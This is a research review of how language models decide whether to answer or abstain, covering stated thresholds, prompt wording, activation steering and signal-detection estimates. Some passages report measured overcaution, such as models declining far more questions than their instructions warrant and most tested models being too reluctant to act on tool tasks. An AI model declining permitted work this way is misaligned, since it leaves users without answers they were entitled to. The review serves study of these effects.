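When a prompt states a confidence threshold, the model only needs to compare it with its own confidence. Several large models abstained more often as researchers raised the threshold, though they often made choices that didn't follow the instruction. Changing the threshold had little effect on small open models, but adding one line about how to abstain changed most of their decisions.

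### Thresholds from 0 to 100%

After letting models choose freely, Kumaran and colleagues gave them the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions with a threshold in the prompt, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They instructed the model to pick an option, privately rate the chance it was right, and output the option's number only if that rating was above the threshold. Otherwise the model was to output 5 to request advice from an "oracle" model. GPT-4o's whole reply was a single digit, so it couldn't write out its rating or the comparison.

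GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and so did Gemma after the researchers changed its prompt. In all four models, confidence measured in the first phase, when they could not abstain, still predicted which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.11, and adding confidence raised it to 0.24. Threshold and confidence had effects of about the same size, while difficulty, wording and the retrieval score added little. These results are consistent with the prompt influencing how many questions a model declines and its confidence influencing which ones.

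However, GPT-4o did not apply the thresholds as stated. When one of four options is right, the best guess has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a model told to answer above 10% confidence has no reason to decline any question. Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at that threshold. The accuracy of its answers also rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the threshold.

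### GPT-4o's fitted rule

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model like the one for free choices, with the stated threshold T as an extra predictor. The model is equally likely to answer and to abstain when

T = shift + scale × C + adjustment × D,

where C is its earlier confidence in percent and D is how easy the question is. The scale is the number of points of threshold that one point of confidence offsets. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and no adjustment for difficulty, so that it would be indifferent when the threshold equaled its confidence.

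GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to answer as to abstain when the stated threshold was 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%, ignoring the small effect of difficulty. Under the instructions, it should have answered such questions at any threshold below 80%.

We can turn the formula around to find the confidence that GPT-4o needed for even odds of answering:

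C = (T + 97.6) / 1.80.

This gives a required confidence of 54% at a stated threshold of 0, 82% at a threshold of 50% and 96% at a threshold of 75%. Each 10-point rise in the stated threshold raised the required confidence by about 5.6 points. GPT-4o therefore adjusted in the right direction, but by only a little more than half the stated amount, and it started from 54%, a figure that was not in the prompt. When GPT-4o had chosen freely, the statistical model based on confidence alone had estimated its threshold at 56%. The prompts differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if GPT-4o had a default level of caution that the instruction only partly changed.

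Kumaran and colleagues interpret the scale of 1.80 to mean that GPT-4o gives its own confidence nearly twice as much weight as the threshold. The figure could also result from how they measured confidence, because temperature scaling had pulled GPT-4o's probabilities closer together. If the model relies on an internal signal that varies more widely, one point of measured confidence corresponds to more than one point of that signal, and the scale comes out above 1 even if the model doesn't overweight its confidence.

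The shift from answering to abstaining was also very gradual. For questions at 80% confidence, the fitted curve predicts that the model abstains 18% of the time even at a stated threshold of 0.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Indifference point at 80% confidence, as reported | The same for a question of average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | Little different |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 70% |
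| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 62% |

The reported indifference points leave out the adjustment for difficulty, so in effect they assume a question that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs. The last column adds the adjustment back, using the published coefficients. The adjustment makes the most difference for DeepSeek, which Kumaran and colleagues describe as close to perfect. When DeepSeek was 80% confident on a question of average difficulty, it was more likely to answer than abstain at any threshold up to about 96%, so it was too willing to answer.

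### Choosing a prompt that works

With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on an average of 34% above that. The threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. Under 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, the researchers kept the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at that threshold, with Gemma abstaining on 100% of questions.

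This selection guaranteed that Gemma would respond to the threshold at least at the top of the range. The threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.34 for Gemma, against 0.09 to 0.11 for the other three models. Only Gemma's prompt was chosen for producing a strong response, so the higher figure doesn't show that Gemma follows thresholds better. A threshold of 100% is also a poor test. No one can be more than 100% sure, so a model can treat it as an instruction to output 5 every time, regardless of its confidence.

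The link with confidence is more reliable, because the researchers didn't use confidence to choose the prompt. Gemma's earlier confidence still predicted which questions it declined, but adding it to the regression raised the pseudo-R² only from 0.34 to 0.37.

Gemma's first result shows that we can conclude little from a model ignoring a threshold in one prompt, because the model might respond to the same instruction worded slightly differently. But if a researcher has to search for that wording, the response shows only that the model can adjust to a threshold, not that it usually does.

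### Frontier models that abstained more and still lost points

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on SimpleQA with free-text answers. Their prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold, and gave abstentions a credit equal to that threshold. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, they all scored lower than a model that abstains on every question would.

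The table gives their average scores as Moon quotes them. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. The last row shows a small open model that Moon tested the same way, but with 200 questions from a revised version of the benchmark and a different grader.

| Model | Score at 75% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
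| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.36 | −1.17 |

With a penalty of 3, the total score is negative when there are fewer than three right answers for every wrong one, which means that less than 75% of the answers given are right. With a penalty of 9, a negative score means that less than 90% are right. The frontier models scored below zero at both thresholds, so their answers were less reliable than the prompt required.

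There are at least two possible reasons. The models may have compared their confidence with the threshold correctly but been too confident, or they may have raised their thresholds by less than they should have. Either would produce the same scores.

The small model's scores are another reason for caution. OLMo 3 7B got 6% of these questions right when the prompt stated no rule. At the 75% threshold, it answered 24 of the 200 questions and got every one wrong. It still scored close to GPT-5 because it declined the other 176.

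### One added line

Moon ran the most detailed test of stated thresholds, on 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The checkpoints came from three stages of later training in each of four open model families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon also ran exploratory tests on eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The main comparison used 500 short factual questions and the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Half of the prompts also contained the line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold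 should raise it.

| Abstention rate at stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% | Rule alone | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24%, 20%, 19% | 93%, 91%, 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80%, 70%, 68% | 97%, 97%, 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8%, 4%, 3% | 82%, 76%, 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53%, 54%, 59% | 88%, 89%, 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17%, 16%, 14% | 38%, 40%, 41% |
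| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 17%, 19% | 63%, 66%, 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40%, 36%, 37% | 97%, 98%, 98% |

Moon chose this line because it had worked in an earlier trial on separate questions, so it isn't a typical change of wording. It also raised abstention to 93%, so a stricter threshold could add at most 7 percentage points.

That ceiling doesn't explain all the results. Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and two other models had plenty of room to abstain more, but none did so by more than 3.4 points. Without the line there was even more room, yet the average fell.

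Another possibility is that the models followed the rule but had very little confidence, though OLMo 3 7B's stated confidence contradicts this. A model with less than 50% confidence on nearly every question should decline nearly all of them at every threshold, and OLMo 3 7B did decline 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold. When Moon made it answer those, it got only 32% right. Yet when asked how likely its answers were to be correct, it gave 90% or more for 93% of them. At the 75% threshold, under the rule alone, it declined about 65% of questions despite stating a confidence above 75% in its answers to them. In RiskEval, models usually made the opposite mistake, answering when their stated confidence was too low.

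Moon also varied the wording while keeping the threshold at 75%. The table gives average abstention rates for the 12 checkpoints.

| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| An order to answer only above 75%, "Otherwise, abstain" | 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule | 20% |
| An order to answer only above 75%, with a penalty of 3 points and "I don't know" at 0 | 24% |
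| An order to reply "I don't know" below 75%, with points for each outcome | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

All but one of these prompts state the same threshold, yet abstention ranges from 9% to 91%. The four highest rates come from the four prompts that give the model words for abstaining, either "I don't know" or "I abstain". The other three tell the model to abstain without giving it words to use. Some of these models may answer questions under those three prompts because they don't understand the instruction, rather than because of their confidence.

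### "Unknown" options and orders to answer

Prompts other than Moon's also show the effect of naming a way to abstain. Ling and colleagues (2026), whom Moon cites, found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Adding an instruction raised the number of questions the model abstained on from 0 to 100.

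The second result is less dramatic than it sounds. The starting rate of 0% partly reflects the method of counting, because a reply counted as an abstention only if it began with "ABSTAIN", which a model is unlikely to write unless told to. The researchers also supplied no evidence with the questions and treated abstaining as the correct response to all of them, so a model could get a perfect score by obeying the instruction every time, whether or not it knew the answers.

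Instructions not to abstain also make models answer more often. Moon told the checkpoints never to abstain and to make their best guess if unsure, and every checkpoint attempted at least 88% of 1,000 questions. OLMo 3 7B attempted about 95%, although it had declined 70% of the same questions when the prompt stated a threshold of 75%. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the same kind of instruction, and it nearly stopped abstaining.

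Telling a model to answer every question amounts to setting a threshold of 0, which doesn't require the model to use its confidence. Moon's checkpoints largely followed this instruction, but they did not respond sensibly to thresholds that required them to use their confidence.

### Choices that contradict each other

Moon ran 1,000 questions at thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%, using the rule without the added line, to check for reversals, in which a model declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a higher one. On average, a checkpoint showed reversals on 13.5% of the questions. The rate was 30% to 40% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints and 1% to 3% for the three OLMo 2 checkpoints. The OLMo 2 checkpoints declined only about 3% to 5% of questions at the 75% threshold, which left few opportunities for reversals, so their low rates aren't a sign of compliance.

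Some reversals may come from nearly tied decisions. In the main experiment, Moon always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would give the same reply. In a smaller test, Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at the 75% threshold. OLMo 3 7B made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions, compared with 67% to 82% for the final versions of the other three families. Changing "75%" to "90%" could shift such an unstable decision in either direction, as might any other small change to the prompt.

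Near-ties can explain why individual choices flipped, but those flips should go in both directions about equally often, so near-ties don't explain why the average abstention rate fell as the threshold rose. Moon also notes that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence, in which case a reversal wouldn't prove noncompliance. This test can't resolve that identification problem.

### Telling the model its chance of being right

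Moon also tried giving the model the probability that its answer was correct, so that the model didn't need to estimate it. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and this probability, followed by the scoring rule and a request to either give the answer or abstain. Moon used 50 questions, seven probabilities from 20% to 95%, and thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

At a stated probability of 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. At 20%, 40% or 95%, it should make the same choice at both thresholds. Moon measured how far the model's probability of giving the answer dropped when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, then subtracted the average drop at 20%, 40% and 95% from the average drop at the other four stated probabilities. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold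 scores 0.

The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A score of 1 is hard to reach, because a model that switches gradually scores lower even if its thresholds are correct. Moon calculates that one fairly gradual response with correct thresholds would score 0.22, and the checkpoints scored far below that too.

The average hides movement in some models' cut-offs. OLMo 3 7B's cut-off, the supplied probability at which it was indifferent between answering and abstaining, was 55% when the threshold was 50% and 68% when it was 90%. A 40-point increase in the threshold therefore raised the cut-off by 13 points. The same increase raised GPT-4o's cut-off by about 22 points according to the fitted formula, though in a very different test. Tulu 3's cut-off fell slightly as the threshold rose, and OLMo 2 barely responded even to the supplied probability.

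OLMo 3's decisions depended almost entirely on the supplied probability, but Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's depended about equally on that probability and on the model's own P(True) for the answer. For those two families, the test didn't fully remove the influence of the model's own confidence.

Moon repeated the test without a question or an answer, telling the model only that it had a candidate answer to a quiz question. The average score rose to 0.18. For the Tulu 3 checkpoints, it rose from 0.03–0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51. The models that Wu and colleagues tested may have done better with gambles because the probability was known or because there was no exam question. Tulu 3 was given the probability in both of Moon's versions, but it did much worse when the prompt included the question and its own answer. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the question or answer itself, perhaps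 because it triggers a habit of answering, or because the model's own opinion of the answer interferes with its use of the number in the prompt. Moon used only one prompt per combination in the version without a question, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Two of the exploratory models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached the level that Moon had set in advance as a sign of applying the threshold. They scored 0.46 and 0.31, each on 20 questions. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

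The models could still have been following the rule if their confidence was below 50% or above 90% on nearly every question, because then few decisions should change, but their stated confidence doesn't fit this. Qwen3-14B reported at least 90% confidence in 87% of its answers but declined about two thirds of the questions. It seems able to compare two numbers in a prompt without making the same comparison when one of them is its own confidence.

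### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer who wants a threshold of 75% can apply it to the model's answers instead of relying on the model to do so. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question and kept only the answers whose recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold. The table compares this external threshold with the prompt that contained the "I abstain" line.

| Threshold | Questions answered: line | Questions answered: external | Answers that were right: line | Answers that were right: external |
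|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

Raising the external threshold can't increase coverage, because the recalibrated values don't change. At 50%, the external threshold scored clearly higher than the line for all 12 checkpoints, mainly because it let through many more answers. At 75% and 90%, the differences were small or uncertain.

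The wording of the threshold line made the models decline far too many questions for a threshold of 50%, but the few they answered were mostly ones they were likely to get right. When made to answer everything, the checkpoints got about 47% of all questions right on average, but about 85% of the ones they would have chosen to answer with the line in the prompt. Taking the same number of questions with the highest P(True) gave 87% to 89%, which was not clearly better.

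The questions used for recalibration have to resemble the ones the external threshold will be applied to. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than if it had always abstained. Raising the threshold still couldn't increase coverage, but the cut-off was wrong for the new questions.

A model can also score well without responding to the threshold. With the rule alone, OLMo 2 32B averaged 0.83 points at a threshold of 75%, above the 0.75 for always abstaining. But it declined about as often at a threshold of 50% (40% of questions) as at 90% (37%). Its usual level of caution happened to suit these questions at 75%.

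### What counts as an abstention

When a model answers in its own words, it may be unclear whether it is abstaining. It may discuss the topic without giving an answer, or write that it isn't sure and then name someone anyway. Moon used a language model to grade each reply as correct, wrong or not attempted, and compared its grades with the results of a simple search for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence.

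Under the rule with a 75% threshold, the language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions. In about 8% of all replies, the grader found an abstention that the first sentence didn't declare. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were undeclared in this way. Conversely, OLMo 3 7B began 64 of 1,000 replies with a phrase about not knowing, but the grader counted those replies as answers.

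The language-model grader agreed with human-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of replies, compared with 84% for the phrase rule. But a vague reply that never gives an answer isn't clearly a decision to abstain, and it is even less clear that the model compared a probability with 75%. For three of the four families, the low abstention rates under the rule alone may partly measure how often the models gave vague replies.

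Moon also tested whether abstention follows confidence. With the language-model grader, the checkpoints withheld more correct answers on average than they would have by declining the same number of questions with the lowest P(True). Moon calls this comparison fragile because the size of the gap changed with the grader and with the treatment of answers that differed between prompts.

None of this weakens the main finding about the added line, because models told to write "I abstain" did so explicitly, and the two methods of counting disagreed on only 0.4% of replies.

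### Why the larger models responded

Kumaran and colleagues found that abstention rose with the threshold, while Moon found that it hardly changed. Moon's main comparison covered a narrower range of thresholds (50% to 90%, compared with 0 to 100%), but that can't account for the difference. GPT-4o's fitted curve predicts that if the model abstains on a question half the time at a threshold of 50%, it will abstain 78% of the time at 90%.

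The studies differed in several other ways.

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the models | 27 to 671 billion parameters where known; GPT-4o's size is undisclosed | 3 to 8 billion, exploratory tests up to 32 billion |
| Questions | Four options, with 5 for abstaining | Free-text answers |
| Meaning of abstaining | Asking an oracle for advice | Giving no answer, for partial credit |
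| Request to rate confidence first | Yes | No |

Any of these could matter. In a multiple-choice test, the model answers or abstains with a single digit, and the options give it specific answers to be confident about. A model may also be more likely to ask an oracle than to leave the user with no answer, which could help explain why GPT-4o abstained so often at very low thresholds. Asking the model to rate its confidence first may make it more likely to compare that confidence with the threshold.

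Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on free-text questions with the same rule as Moon, but with no oracle and no request for a rating. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. On similar questions, the final versions of Moon's four model families did not abstain detectably more at 90% than at 75%. The wording and question format therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something about the models must matter too.

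Model size could explain why the frontier models' results differ from those of Moon's models. In three model families that Moon tested at two sizes, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. OLMo 2's score for this response was 0.01 at 7 billion parameters and 0.25 at 32 billion. But even the 32-billion-parameter models barely changed how often they abstained when deciding whether to give their own answers. The frontier models were also trained differently from Moon's, so size may not be the cause.

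Reasoning at length before answering might also help a model follow the threshold. Moon tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3 on 100 questions, and it abstained on 35% of them at a threshold of 75% and 38% at a threshold of 90%. Those rates include replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which made up 17% and 22% of all replies. Without them, abstention fell from 18% to 16%. Reasoning didn't make this small model follow the threshold, though 100 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

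Gemma 3 27B is the only model in Kumaran and colleagues' study within Moon's range of sizes. With the original prompt, it behaved much like Moon's models, and it responded to the threshold only after a search through 20 paraphrases. Moon tried several wordings at a 75% threshold, but varied the threshold only under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with and without the added line. A similar search might find a wording that makes OLMo 3 or Phi-4 respond too.

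## Tests of whether confidence or the threshold moved

A model may abstain more often because its confidence fell or because its threshold rose, and a sterner prompt could cause either. Researchers have tried to separate the two by altering the model's internal activations, and by using signal detection theory to estimate sensitivity and criterion from its responses.

### Steering Gemma towards answering or abstaining

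In the third phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. This method adds a vector to the numbers that pass between the model's layers. They reused the prompt from their test of free choices, which offered four possible answers and a fifth option to decline, so changes in wording can't explain the results.

They built the vectors as follows:

1. They gave Gemma the prompt with a separate set of questions and recorded its activations at the last token before its answer.
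2. They kept only the questions it answered correctly, so that the vectors would capture differences in confidence, not accuracy.
3. For each question they calculated a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of option 5.
4. From the 75 questions with the largest margins and the 75 with the smallest, they chose 25 each, balancing how often Gemma had picked each option number.
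5. They subtracted the average activations of the small-margin group from those of the large-margin group. The result was the high-confidence vector, and reversing its sign gave the low-confidence vector.

In the large-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 64% and option 5 had 12%. In the small-margin group, the figures were 29% and 27%.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested the vectors on 500 new questions, adding them at one layer at a time. They scaled each vector to 3% of the usual size of the activations at that layer, then multiplied it by a factor of 0.5 to 2. The effect peaked at layer 31, and they averaged the main results over layers 30 to 40. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering, and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

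Steering changed how many questions Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which ones to answer. Its answers were right 59.2% of the time at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. If steering didn't otherwise change its answers, the additional ones at the high-confidence extreme were right about 51% of the time. Either a lower threshold or a general rise in confidence would have this effect.

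### Did confidence carry the effect?

To find out which had changed, Kumaran and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate changes. They tested two:

- A shift in confidence, measured as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in option 5's probability.
- A change in the decision rule. They fitted one curve that predicted abstention from the best answer's probability without steering, and another with steering. The difference between the curves, at the model's confidence on a given question, measured how far the rule had moved.

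Each unit of steering strength lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. Of that decrease, 0.55 (67%) came through confidence and 0.22 (26%) through the decision rule. When the researchers controlled for question difficulty, the share through confidence was 71%.

A direct effect of −0.32 remained, which is 39% of the total effect. The three percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the excess to the nonlinear scale and still regard the relative sizes as meaningful.

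The confidence measure is a more serious problem. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained when option 5 was more probable than every real answer, that is, when the margin was below zero. The mediation analysis uses the change in that same margin as its measure of confidence, so the measure was bound to predict abstention well, whatever had caused the margin to change.

Suppose steering's only effect was to double the odds of option 5 against each of the other options. The table starts from Gemma's actual averages without steering, 37% for the best answer and 25% for option 5.

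| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 37% | 30% |
| Other three answers together | 38% | 30% |
| Option 5 | 25% | 40% |
| Margin | +12 points | −10 points |
| Best answer's share among the four real answers | 49% | 49% |

Gemma would now abstain, although it favours its best answer over the other three exactly as much as before. Its readiness to abstain has increased, but the analysis would record a 22-point fall in confidence because the five probabilities must add up to 100%. This constraint also helps explain why the best answer's probability fell so reliably when option 5's rose (the correlation was −0.89).

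The vectors have a similar weakness. Gemma had nearly chosen option 5 on the small-margin questions, so the difference between the groups may include a general tendency to choose that option as well as uncertainty about the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues' results with GPT-4o support this concern. When they stated thresholds in the prompt, they grouped GPT-4o's choices by threshold and by confidence from the first phase, which had no option to abstain. Abstention correlated 0.63 with the threshold and −0.69 with confidence. When they instead used confidence measured under the threshold prompt, the correlations were 0.11 and −0.91. They concluded that this later confidence already reflected the instruction. The probabilities in the mediation analysis also come from a prompt that offered abstention, so they may partly reflect the decision they are supposed to explain.

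One remedy would be to rescale the probabilities of the four real answers to sum to one and use the best answer's rescaled probability as the measure of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled them this way to compare confidence between phases, but not in the mediation analysis.

The steering result doesn't depend on that analysis. Steering Gemma along an internal difference between its firm and hesitant answers can change whether it abstains, even when the prompt stays the same, so it is hard to explain abstention as a reaction to wording alone. But the result is not evidence that Gemma adapts its threshold to incentives, because the stakes never changed and the researchers made the internal change themselves. A model with a fixed threshold could respond to steering in the same way.

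### Evidence from before the model can abstain

Kumaran's follow-up study avoids part of this problem. Kumaran recorded activations from Gemma 4 31B just after the model had answered, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. Steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence then shifted the model's later decisions to commit to its answer or abstain. This direction can't just be an inclination towards an "abstain" option, because the model had no such option at that point.

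The internal state being steered may still not be confidence, meaning an estimated chance of being right. Kumaran trained probes (simple classifiers) on the same activations. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was correct levelled off at about 0.66. The directions for the decision and for correctness were nearly at right angles, so moving the activations along one would hardly move them along the other. If the internal state is a readiness to stand by an answer, as Kumaran argues, it could already combine confidence with caution, and steering it would change both.

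In the original study, Kumaran and colleagues used linear regression to predict each measure of confidence from Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer, again in the phase with no option to abstain. At layer 37, the activations explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% in verbal confidence. Much of this was specific to each measure. The activations explained 45 percentage points more of the variation in token-probability confidence than verbal confidence did, and 27 points more of the variation in verbal confidence than token-probability confidence did.

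The share explained for token-probability confidence rose until the final layer, where it reached 74%, whereas the share for verbal confidence peaked around layers 37 to 40 and then fell. Verbal confidence therefore seems to draw on an intermediate state of the model rather than its final probabilities.

Gemma's activations did not appear to contain better information about its errors than the two confidence measures did. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on these activations. Whatever it detected beyond the two confidence measures predicted later abstention no better than chance (0.51).

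The signal in these activations predicted Gemma's later abstentions beyond what the two confidence measures could. It remained when the researchers controlled for all four answer probabilities, the gap between the top two, and how evenly the probability was spread, so it wasn't just more detailed information about those probabilities. It could be a form of confidence that the usual measures miss, or a tendency to decline certain sets of options. Decoding can't determine which, because a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

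### Features that make a model decline

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for the internal features behind "I don't know" using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. In Google's small Gemma 2 2B, one feature was more active for people, films, cities and songs the model could recall facts about, and another was more active for those it couldn't.

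They found these features in the base model, before chat training, but the features also affected whether the chat model declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar entities, and also produced a refusal for a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about a player who didn't exist. Chat training may therefore have linked declining to familiarity features that the base model already had.

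Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined whether the model normally relies on these features. They reproduced the strong effect of steering, which raised abstention on unfamiliar entities from 33% to 79%. But this kind of steering adds a vector about twice the size of the activations, which pushes the feature far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary questions. When they set the unknown-entity feature to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

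They also paired questions about known and unknown entities. In an installation test, they copied a feature's value from the question about the unknown entity into the question about the known one. In a removal test, they did the reverse. They measured how much of the natural difference in abstention each swap reproduced or removed. Besides single features, they tested broader "directions", calculated as the average difference in activations between known and unknown entities.

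| What they swapped | Reproduced by installation | Eliminated by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, known–unknown direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, known–unknown direction | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two single features had any effect clearly different from zero. Llama's direction was almost enough to produce the difference, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. Gemma's direction showed the opposite pattern.

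These results limit what we can conclude from Kumaran and colleagues' experiment too, since it also used average differences as vectors. Their vectors were much smaller, at most 6% of the size of the activations, so they were less likely to push the model into an unnatural state. But the experiment shows only that the vectors can control abstention, not that Gemma ordinarily decides through the same mechanism.

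Familiarity is also evidence about whether the model can answer, so it belongs with confidence. None of this work isolates a general default of declining, or a part of the model that stores how much confidence it requires before answering. The nearest result is about whether to call a tool, not whether to answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Shi and others, who found an offset for or against tool calls in a model's internal features and cancelled it by steering. Such an offset resembles a threshold, but Shi and others did not measure sensitivity separately.

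### Sensitivity and criterion in models that act

Signal detection studies estimate the two quantities from responses alone. Most of them concern decisions other than declining a factual question.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *AgentAbstain*. They gave AI agents some tasks on which they should act and others on which they should abstain. Abstaining counted as a hit on a task that called for it and as a false alarm on a task the agent should have carried out. A higher criterion therefore means that a model is more inclined to act.

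Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, sensitivity hardly changed (from 1.27 to 1.32), but the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was about as good at telling the two kinds of task apart, but more willing to act. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion from 0.13 to 0.47. The criteria also clustered by company, with Anthropic's models near neutral and Google's more inclined to act. Since the tasks were the same, these differences must come from the models, which fits the idea that each has a default level of caution. They don't show whether that level would change with the stakes.

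Dong and colleagues studied whether models recognise when a tool would help. They argue that the criterion measured by an ordinary benchmark can't be compared across tests, because it depends on the mix of examples. Their test, FLIPACT, scores every question by how much the tool would help. For example, a humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room, which it improves by two steps, and −2 in a dangerously wet room, which it makes two steps worse. The model should say "Yes" whenever the score is above zero.

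They then fitted a curve for each model:

probability of "Yes" = σ(a × (score − τ)),

where σ is the same function as in Kumaran and colleagues' fits. The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the score at which "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, is the criterion. A positive τ means that the model says "Yes" less often than it should.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size. With reasoning turned off, they could determine the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act. Size didn't determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had values of +2.18 and −1.10.

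Part of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The researchers checked this with reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means the model should act. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference explained nearly all of the reluctance. A model that often picks an "abstain" option could likewise prefer that label.

To move the criterion, the researchers derived a vector from each model's own "Yes" and "No" answers and added it while the model ran. On When2Call, a benchmark about when to call a tool, this raised Mistral-24B's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 56% to 60%. Of the 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four also passed both checks that the effect was specific to this vector. Sensitivity stayed fairly stable, partly because the researchers considered only steering strengths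 that kept it within 25% of its original value.

This vector closely resembles the one Kumaran and colleagues used. Both come from comparing cases where the model itself was inclined to give one response with cases where it was inclined to give the other. But Kumaran and colleagues interpret the effect mainly as a change in confidence, while Dong and colleagues interpret it as a change in criterion. Signal detection measures can't be used to tell which interpretation is right.

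Dong and colleagues also trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, and did not steer the trained models. The table shows the results on questions that were not used in training.

| Model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Criterion before | Criterion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
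| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant, though the data couldn't rule out a meaningful change for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B. Training a model to imitate a copy steered in a random direction moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. On FLIPACT, most of the shift was a stronger preference for "Yes". But on six other benchmarks, two of which didn't use "Yes" and "No", the models also became more ready to act. Training can therefore store a different level of readiness in a model's weights, so that it persists without an instruction in the prompt. The researchers chose the new level, and the models did not work it out from rewards or penalties.

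### Manipulations that should move only the criterion

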